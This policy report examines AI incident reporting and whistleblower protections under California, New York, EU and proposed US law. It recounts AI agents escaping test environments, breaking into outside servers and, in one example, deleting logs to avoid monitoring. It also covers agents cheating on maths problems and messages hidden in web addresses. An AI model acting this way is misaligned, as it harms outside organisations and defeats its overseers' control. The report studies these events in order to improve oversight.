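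The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified and used, offered a briefing, and said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. A phone call to the agency's 24-hour security centre would probably have been faster.

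California's SB 53 would not have helped Australia. The breach does not appear to have been reportable, because nobody was hurt and nothing in the published timeline suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even when an incident is reportable, the law requires the developer to tell the state, not the organisation whose system its agent entered. This gap mattered more for Services Australia, which learned of its breach from OpenAI, than for Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected that intrusion to OpenAI's own test.

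### California's first year

Cal OES runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers also use the portal to file their summaries of risks from internal use. Cal OES must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, but its first report is not due until 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The main public evidence from the first year is therefore Snow's testimony about an incident that did not have to be reported.

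Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A low count of incident reports in January would not settle the question, because the reporting threshold is so high that there could be no reports whether every developer obeyed the law or none did.

The Carnegie Endowment's November study, *Trust but Verify* (2026), calls SB 53 a critical first step. The study describes a system in which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies check it, and says California still has to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government". It also lists how the state triages incident information among the early choices that will shape its oversight for years. The August testimony supports the study's concern about reporting, since the state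 can check a company's account only if it receives one.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. On 18 November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

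### A federal or shared database

From January, a developer with an incident that falls under all three sets of rules will have to report it to California, New York and the EU. No federal law requires a report to the US government, but both state laws let the responsible state office accept a future federal reporting rule as a substitute. Under California's SB 53, the federal rule must be at least roughly as strict but need not require reports to California. A developer could then comply with California law without state officials learning of the incident, unless federal officials passed the report on.

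The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a Senate bill from Mark Warner and Thom Tillis that never passed, would have created a shared database for voluntary reports, including near misses. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI security threats. More recently, the Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael to build a reporting system for developers.

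Arnold and Llerena prioritize getting reports to people who can act on them over having a single database. They want states to share reports with governors, legislators and federal agencies, the United States to exchange selected information with allies, and governments to warn companies that have the same vulnerability. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetches software packages. Another developer with a similar service would want to know about the flaw within days, but would not need to know whose models had escaped.

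People would also need to read a database carefully. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed billions of past runs. A developer that reviewed none of its runs might report no incidents and look safer. Each entry should therefore record how the developer found the incident, and each developer should say how much of its agents' activity it checks.

### Making late, vague and missing reports less likely

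If the reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, the company has an incentive not to look for one. To counter this, regulators could require developers to review the logs of any agent test within a fixed time, such as seven days. In the Medicare case, that would have moved discovery from August to late June. The reporting period should also start when the developer has good reason to suspect an incident, as under the EU Code, rather than when its lawyers finish classifying it.

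Short deadlines can distract engineers from containing an incident, because the same engineers are the ones who can explain it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full report after the developer has resolved the problem. They think many incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, could have relaxed deadlines. That seems right for the full report to a regulator, but the victim needs to know immediately because it may have to change passwords or shut down a server. The developer should contact a person at the affected organisation and confirm that they received the message.

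California and New York ask for very little detail. A report needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. For the Monday example, this would do:

*On 1 February 2027 a model under internal test entered an outside company's server and deleted log entries to avoid our monitoring. We consider this deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. The incident involved internal use.*

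An official could not tell from this whether the test environment was badly built or the model was unusually capable. Arnold and Llerena list questions that would help:

- How hard was the test environment to escape, and what had the developer told the model to do?
- Which safeguards were off?
- How did the developer detect the breach, how long did that take, and had anything similar happened before?
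- Is any harm continuing, and when will the developer use the model again?

The EU Code comes closer because it requires a signatory to describe the chain of events and its response, update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission can also compel answers. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review reports but gives it no power of its own to demand more information. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute, even when a company lets outsiders investigate. METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, though it had noticed irregular behaviour in May.

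A company may also stay silent because a report could lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or a delayed launch. If it thinks officials have a one-in-ten chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected cost of California's maximum fine is $100,000, which is too small to outweigh even a week's delay to an important model. At the same odds, the expected cost of the EU's maximum fine is €60 million for a developer with €20 billion in turnover.

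Larger fines would help, and so would making honest reports safer. The European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice. US pilots get stronger protection. They can report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, though accidents and crimes are not covered.

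A similar rule for AI could bar officials from using a report as evidence for a fine if it was prompt and complete, but let them act on facts they found elsewhere. It should not block claims by victims, who did not choose to take part in the test. It also should not cover a developer that reports the same failure three times without fixing it. Without some protection, the companies that disclose most will keep attracting the most scrutiny. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face hack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, though Meta disclosed its own within days.

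## Legal protection for employees who report concerns

When a developer reports an incident late or not at all, an employee may be the only person who can tell officials about it. An employee who does so can lose their job, and sometimes shares worth far more than a year's salary. California has protected some of these employees since January 2026, and EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but many people who work on frontier models still have little protection.

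### Disputes at OpenAI

When Daniel Kokotajlo left his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to disparage it. He risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity (shares he had already earned), according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). He refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after press reports about the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said then that he had not known about the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

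A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing company information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. Someone who has signed both cannot call the company's model dangerous or explain why.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Without effective government oversight, they wrote, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked companies to:

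- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop threatening people's equity to enforce them;
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI responded by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. It had set up an anonymous hotline and was removing some of the harsher terms from its agreements. The letter's last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

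In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, who had opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, the company told her she was fired for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Landymore reported in Futurism that OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

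Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the three published a letter, and each gave an account of the dismissal.

| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the company gave, by the employee's account |
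|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | The way he communicated with METR |
| Mikita Balesni | The same investigation; an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager | She accessed an executive's email |

Korbak, Balesni and Wang denied telling a news outlet about weaknesses in the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to end that access.

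OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say which documents the researchers had mishandled or which rules they had broken.

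Both sides could be partly right. A researcher might give an auditor more information than company rules allow because he thinks the auditor needs it, and the company could then cite a breach of policy. Whether the dismissal was fair would depend on what the rules said, what he shared and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by people outside the safety team. OpenAI's records on these points are not public.

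Earlier, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner has said that his complaints about the company's security were part of the reason.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law often fails

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but usually for people who report a crime or a breach of a particular set of rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. It would not protect someone who reports that a model can evade its monitors, unless the company has also misled investors about it.

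A dangerous release may not break any law, and most state whistleblower laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal acts. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee if they had warned a government agency in June that the company's test environment was too weak to hold its models. The models broke into Hugging Face the next month.

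This gap narrows as the law requires more of developers. Since January, state law has prohibited large developers in California from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, hiding reportable incidents or ignoring their own safety frameworks. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protected any employee who reported a suspected violation to a government agency. A salesperson who learns that her company has hidden a reportable incident can therefore report it to an agency with legal protection, which she could not have done in 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers this SB 53's major success.

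### SB 53's rules for warnings about danger

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that is not illegal. The text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), applies to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read this to include anyone who works on information security, since stolen weights can be a critical safety incident. A court could also limit it to the few people who work on catastrophic risk.

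To be protected, the employee has to report either a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's duties on developers. The catastrophic risk must meet SB 53's usual threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a model's help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. If a person directs the model to attack a power grid, the risk falls outside the definition however large it is.

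The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. If she is wrong but had good grounds, she keeps her protection.

A covered employee can report a concern to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The law's list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. However, any employee can report a violation of law to that office under the older statute.

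Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses. But the law does not stop a company from trying to work out who wrote a report, which would not be hard if, for example, only six people knew about a failed test.

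An employee can use the internal channel if she believes in "good faith" that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel as the law intends, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under this section if the company dismisses her.

In court, the burden of proof favours the employee. Suppose an engineer writes to the Attorney General on 1 March and the company dismisses her on 20 March, citing missed deadlines. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. To win, the company must then meet a higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

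An employee dismissed for reporting a concern can ask for an injunction before trial, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up. If granted, the injunction stays in force during an appeal. Early relief matters more in AI than in most industries, because an employee who gets her job back after two years will know little about the models then in use.

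The remedies include damages and legal fees, but lawyers disagree about the maximum fine for retaliation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Institute puts the maximum at $10,000, under the general Labor Code. The Institute's reading fits the statute better, because the $1 million penalty is in a different chapter, which covers the developer's reports and safety framework. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every 16 seconds, so it has more reason to fear a lawsuit by the employee than the fine.

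SB 53 would have given employees little protection in any of the OpenAI disputes. It forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from making a protected report, so OpenAI could not use a non-disparagement agreement to block such a report to the Attorney General. OpenAI could still use such an agreement to stop an employee from criticizing it in a newspaper, which Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do. Beiermeister's objections concerned sexual content and children, which probably do not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. Korbak says he lost his job over what he told METR, which is not one of the recipients the law lists. Even if his account is right, he may have no claim under this section unless he also raised a qualifying danger with a manager and can link that to his dismissal.

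### The people SB 53 leaves out

Early drafts of California's AI law protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the final amendments removed everyone except employees. A California Legislature analysis confirms the "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections." *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press investigation, reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry.

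The lack of protection for contractors is a serious gap because companies often hire them to attack their models before launch. A contractor who found that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent could lose the contract for telling the Attorney General. The Institute suggests that someone who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee, but few people would want to rely on that argument when deciding whether to report.

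Despite this criticism, all employees can still report violations of SB 53, and those with extra protection are likely to know most about the risks. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, are more hopeful than Winshell and argue that much depends on how well the Attorney General handles reports. His office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert. A broader bill might also have failed. Even after the amendments, two industry groups opposed the bill and three more wanted further changes, according to a California State Assembly committee. The governor had also vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier. The risk of failure explains why legislators gave up protection for contractors, but it does not show that contractors need it less.

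### European law

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers far more people than California's SB 53: employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. The Institute for Law & AI considers the lack of protection for relatives a particular weakness in California, where couples often both work in AI.

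The directive protects reports of breaches of law, so in principle it has the same gap as ordinary American law. The gap is smaller in practice because an employee who thinks one of the most capable models is dangerous can usually argue that the company has breached its duty to reduce systemic risks. The directive also covers breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without literally breaking it.

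The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. She can go to the company, a national authority or the Commission, in any order. If she is then treated badly at work, a court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that it had a proper reason. In California she would first have to show that her report contributed to the employer's action against her.

The law protects an employee who reports to the press in two main situations. The first is when she has already reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months. The second is when she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that the authorities are likely to ignore the report or expose her to retaliation. The exception for emergencies matters here because most flagship models are replaced in less than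 three months.

The directive's main limitation is that national courts apply the laws implementing it to jobs in their own countries, while most people who build frontier models work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco can send evidence to the EU AI Office, but a European court could hardly order an American company to reinstate her, and SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among the recipients of protected reports.

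Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers Google DeepMind's staff in London. Unlike most American whistleblower laws, it protects workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if the employer has broken no law.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu were to lead a companion bill in the House, according to MeriTalk. Grassley's bill covers current and former employees and is partly a response to restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

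The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths. It also covers an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal the technology, so an employee could report poor protection of a model's weights before anyone took them. Under SB 53, that report would qualify only if the employee could link it to a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law.

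The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

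The bill was still in the Senate's health and labour committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also protects contractors. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Like the frontier AI bills, the Grassley bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

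| | California SB 53 | EU directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill |
| People | Employees who deal with critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Current and former employees; the defence amendment adds contractors |
| Subject | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely ones | Substantial and specific dangers; breaches of federal law; security lapses |
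| Recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | The company, national authorities, the Commission | Congress, the Justice Department, managers |
| Press | No | After other routes fail, or in an emergency | No |

The Great American AI Act, FRONTIER's predecessor, has a whistleblower clause that Sayidali and colleagues think follows good practice only "to an extent". MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE would also help employees indirectly, whatever their own whistleblower clauses say. Each would give developers new legal duties, and employees who reported a breach of those duties could use state laws that protect reports of illegal acts.

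The bills differ in whom an employee could safely talk to. A covered employee in California who reported a catastrophic risk to one of SAFE's resident government evaluators would be reporting to a federal authority. FRONTIER's verifiers are private, so unless Congress adds them to the list of recipients, an employee who spoke frankly to one would have no more protection than Korbak had with METR. This would weaken the system, because verifiers depend on staff to point out what the company's documents omit.

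### How sure an employee has to be

A law that protected only employees whose concerns turned out to be right would deter false alarms, but it would also deter most true ones, because nobody can prove before a release that a model will cause a disaster. In the earlier example of a biology trial, there was a two-in-three chance that the model gave beginners a dangerous amount of help. An employee who reported that result would have good grounds for concern but would be far from able to prove that the model was dangerous.

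Reasonable belief is the better standard for a confidential report to officials. If the employee is wrong, the usual result is an unnecessary inquiry. Officials still need their own evidence before they hold up a model's release, even if the standard for reporting is low.

The Institute points out that SB 53 seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, while New York's law covers significant harm to a single person. An engineer can often tell that a safeguard has failed, but rarely whether 30 or 300 people would die as a result. If her protection depends on that number, she may decide to keep quiet. She is more likely to know whether a danger is "substantial and specific".

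### Former staff and equity

Former employees can speak more freely because the company can no longer fire them, but it may still control their shares or sue them for breach of contract. SB 53 refers to an "employee" and does not mention former staff, so it is unclear whether the law protects them. Grassley's bill and the EU directive both protect former employees.

One argument for a time limit is that a person who left three years ago may know little about current models and may now work for a competitor. Old information does become less useful, but officials can judge that when they read the report. A simpler rule would ban companies from making a person's vested equity depend on silence about safety, and the ban would last as long as the person holds the shares.

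### Trade secrets and classified facts

A useful report often contains a trade secret, such as how the company trained a model or how its monitoring works. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect an employee who discloses one to report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 helps by forbidding developers to prevent employees from making protected reports or punish them for doing so. Congress could protect employees more broadly by extending the trade secret rule to reports of substantial dangers.

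Telling employees how much evidence to send would also help. An engineer who wants to report that a model evaded its monitors needs to give the date, the test and perhaps a few pages of logs. Copying the model's weights is unnecessary, and would create a new danger and give the company a good reason to dismiss her.

Employees need a different channel for reporting classified facts, such as the threshold in the US testing framework. Disclosing them to someone without authorisation can be a crime, and state law cannot change that. An employee with a security clearance may therefore have to leave the most important detail out of a report to California's Attorney General. Congress would have to name a federal recipient with the right clearances, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees, and extend the protection to reports made to it.

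### Going to the press

Public warnings can prompt quick responses. In September 2026, members of Congress called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher went public with fears that AI could escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). OpenAI changed its exit agreements after press coverage, without an order from a regulator.

But a newspaper article also reaches competitors and attackers. If an employee publishes a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, she may cause the harm she wanted to prevent. The EU handles this reasonably well by protecting publication mainly as a last resort or in an emergency. American legislators could copy this approach with a shorter deadline, such as 14 days for a model that is about to launch, and could require the employee to leave out details that would help an attacker. Opinion and general criticism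 need no such limits, since they reveal no secrets.

### Rewards

None of the three measures in the table pays whistleblowers, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. These payments help people who may never work in their industry again.

Under SB 53, where the maximum penalty is $1 million, the same formula would yield at most $100,000 to $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo risked. On the €600 million maximum fine in the earlier AI Act example, it could yield €60 million or more, which could tempt an employee to wait while a small breach became a large one. A reward based on a fine also pays nothing to someone whose early warning prevents the breach. A fund that replaced lost salary and equity for a few years would suit AI better, because it would not depend on how much damage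 the company had done.

### Employers' concerns

AI companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. A few pages about a training method can be very valuable to a rival, and foreign governments try to recruit insiders. In October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an article about the technique behind GPT-6 Astra, though they denied being its source. The company said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". A company that cannot trust its staff may also tell fewer of them about a bad test result, leaving fewer people able to spot the problem.

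*More on SB 53*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that the law's whistleblower provisions have "serious side-effects" and that California already protected whistleblowers well. But California's earlier law did not cover reports of dangers that broke no law. The essay also traces interest in such provisions to the culture of the major laboratories, whose founders saw their work as potentially catastrophic, and that may be where the idea came from.

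Bad-faith reports are a more practical problem. An employee who expects to lose her job could write to the Attorney General first and then call the dismissal retaliation. If she showed that the report contributed to the decision, the company would have to meet a high standard of proof. It can prepare by recording poor performance when it happens. SB 53 also requires the employee to have reasonable cause for her report, and it lets a company discipline someone for unrelated conduct, even while a temporary injunction is in force. EU law goes further and requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports.

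Some employees talk to outside auditors as part of their jobs, and they need clearer rules about what they may share. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then punishing people who allegedly did so. OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules. A court or a board could check that claim if each employee and the auditor had a written list of what the employee may share. The company could still dismiss someone who went beyond the list, but it would have to identify what they shared that wasn't on it.

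## Where to send a safety report and how it should be handled

Legal protection does little good if an employee's warning goes to an office that cannot understand or act on it. In December 2026, someone inside an AI company could report a danger to the company, to two state attorneys general, to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) or to the EU AI Office. Of these, only the company and the EU could stop a launch without going to court.

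### The channels open in December 2026

| Channel | Who reads the report | Can it be anonymous? | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Usually legal or compliance staff, or a contractor | Yes, at large developers in California | Correct a document, repair the model or delay the launch |
| New York Attorney General's portal | The Attorney General's office | Yes | Investigate and sue |
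| California Attorney General's hotline | The Attorney General's staff | SB 53 does not guarantee it | Sue for fines; pass the report on |
| Cal OES portal | Cal OES staff | Confidential, but SB 53 does not guarantee anonymity | Review incidents; pass the report on |
| EU AI Office whistleblower tool | Three dedicated staff | Yes | Demand information, evaluate the model, restrict it in the EU |
| Nonprofit advisers | Advisers and lawyers | Yes | Give advice |

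A company's own channel can be the fastest, because a manager can correct a document the day the report arrives. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from the same year let staff anonymously report breaches to the officer in charge of the policy, and complaints about that officer went to the board.

SB 53 requires large developers to run a "reasonable" process for anonymous safety reports but does not define "reasonable." The Institute for Law & AI points out that the person who receives a report could be an in-house lawyer, whose duty is to the company, or an executive whom the report accuses. The company could also launch a model before the monthly update to the employee or the quarterly report to directors is due.

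In New York, any worker with inside knowledge can write to the Attorney General, Letitia James, through a secure portal. Her office urged AI workers to use it in September, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The office can already enforce the SHIELD Act, a state law that requires reasonable data security, and says its authority also covers hacking and fraud. The portal could therefore be useful for cases the state incident laws miss, such as an AI agent openly breaking into another company's server. However, hacking laws generally require intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count.

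James can also enforce the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reported that a new unit called ASSET will do this work. The act also requires the new office in the Department of Financial Services to set up a reporting channel for developers and the public, but IRMI, an insurance publisher, describes the channel as being only for critical safety incidents.

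California also divides the work between two offices. Cal OES takes incident reports, and the Attorney General takes employees' reports. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the full text of SB 53, requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers and allows, but does not require, it to review those from the public. Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer each call to the appropriate authority. The Institute objects that neither state office has to guarantee anonymity or confidentiality. However, the hotline's statute, section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, requires staff to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, though not afterward.

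The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year, starting on 1 January 2027. Until then there is no public count of how many people have used the channel.

The EU has the most specialised channel. It is open to people with a professional connection to a developer, who can write in any EU language and attach documents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. A secure inbox lets officials ask an anonymous source further questions. The tool opened in November 2025, and Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gives its deadlines:

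- seven working days to confirm receipt;
- 14 working days to say whether the AI Office is competent to handle the case;
- three months to report what it has done, or six in exceptional cases.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that the office's staff need a source's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. AIWI is a nonprofit that connects AI insiders with lawyers who work for free. It calls the reporting tool promising but says it cannot verify the protections in practice, and it discloses that it advised on the tool's policies. People outside the EU can also use the tool but would have to rely on its confidentiality.

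AIWI recommends seeing a lawyer before contacting any authority. A lawyer can work out which laws the reported conduct might breach and which recipients a person can report to with legal protection. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission may be able to protect some Americans if the company has misled its shareholders, but they must follow a separate procedure. Conversations with a lawyer are normally privileged, but those with a nonprofit's non-lawyer advisers may not be.

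### Hotlines for AI agents

Two hotlines for AI agents to report misbehaviour by other agents opened in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, set up one of them, the AI Contact Hotline, for agents whose internet access only lets them fetch web pages. The agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests, and the hotline's server reads the message when the request arrives.

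The other service, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access. *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026) reports that it accepts a one-line command from an agent, also takes reports from people, and lets the sender mark a report as public.

Сизов also describes a Google DeepMind study that suggests some agents would use such a service. The researchers gave 100 agents a series of mathematical problems. One agent found a loophole, the cheating spread, and the group "solved" 34 extremely hard problems in 27 minutes. But about a quarter of the agents opposed the cheating. They checked the fake proofs, warned other agents and complained to the organisers. When they got no help, they reported the cheating through a tool meant for software faults.

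An agent with no internet access cannot reach either hotline, and a careful developer would run a dangerous test that way. The recipient also cannot easily tell whether a message is true, or whether it came from an agent or from a person who fetched the same web address. An attacker could plant instructions that make an agent send a false accusation. An agent that can send a warning in a web address could also leak a password or a trade secret that way. Greenblatt is a private researcher with no power over a developer, so he would have to persuade the company or an official to look into a credible message.

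It would be safer for developers to give agents a tool inside the test environment for sending reports to the security team. The DeepMind agents used the fault-reporting tool, which suggests that this could work. An outside hotline would still be of some use if the security team ignored the reports or other agents had tampered with the internal tool.

### What nuclear and aviation safety can teach

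The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) receives a few hundred allegations a year about the plants and companies it licenses. Normally, a review board considers each allegation and the NRC writes to the person who made it within 30 days. The NRC tries to finish most technical cases within about six months. The board may send NRC inspectors or ask the plant's owner to investigate and reply. It generally avoids asking the owner if the details would reveal who complained.

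The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can act quickly on a safety report. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down about a week after hearing that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. The NRC had inspectors at the plant, engineers who understood the danger and the legal power to stop the reactors. No recipient of AI safety reports has all three. The Peach Bottom report was also easier to check, because anyone can see that an operator is asleep, but finding out whether a model's safeguards work requires a test.

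The Aviation Safety Reporting System, the confidential system NASA runs for pilots and other aviation workers, receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Two analysts read each report within three working days and look for hazards that need an immediate alert. They may call the person who filed the report for details before they remove the names. People trust NASA with their own mistakes because it is not the regulator and cannot punish anyone.

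An AI version of NASA's reporting system for pilots would not have the same advantages. With 100,000 reports, analysts can spot a confusing runway sign because 40 pilots mention it, and no single pilot stands out. At an AI company, perhaps a dozen people work on a particular safeguard, so removing names may not hide the source. Many pilots also report their own errors, while an AI employee is more likely to accuse an employer that wants to release a model next week. NASA can pass on a warning but cannot order an airline to stop flying, so an AI body with the same powers could not stop the release.

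The NRC is therefore the better precedent for a dangerous launch, but its usual six-month timetable is far too slow, because Anthropic and OpenAI each release a flagship model about every two months on average. A system like NASA's would suit small failures and near misses, which developers could learn from without a formal investigation.

### Ten days before a launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model in the United States and the EU on 21 January 2027. On 11 January, an engineer reads the draft safety report, which says the model's filter stopped 198 of 200 requests for help with biological weapons. She knows that the filter stopped only 161 when the same requests were reworded for a second run, which the draft does not mention.

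She asks the colleague in charge of the report, who tells her on Tuesday morning that the second run used an outdated filter. She thinks the filter was the version the company is about to launch, but her manager will not reopen the question. That evening she decides to report her concern outside the company.

| Date | California and New York Attorneys General | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 January | Receive her report | Receives her report |
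| Wednesday 13 to Friday 15 January | Can question the company and subpoena records | Can ask the company for information |
| Monday 18 January | Closed for a public holiday | Open |
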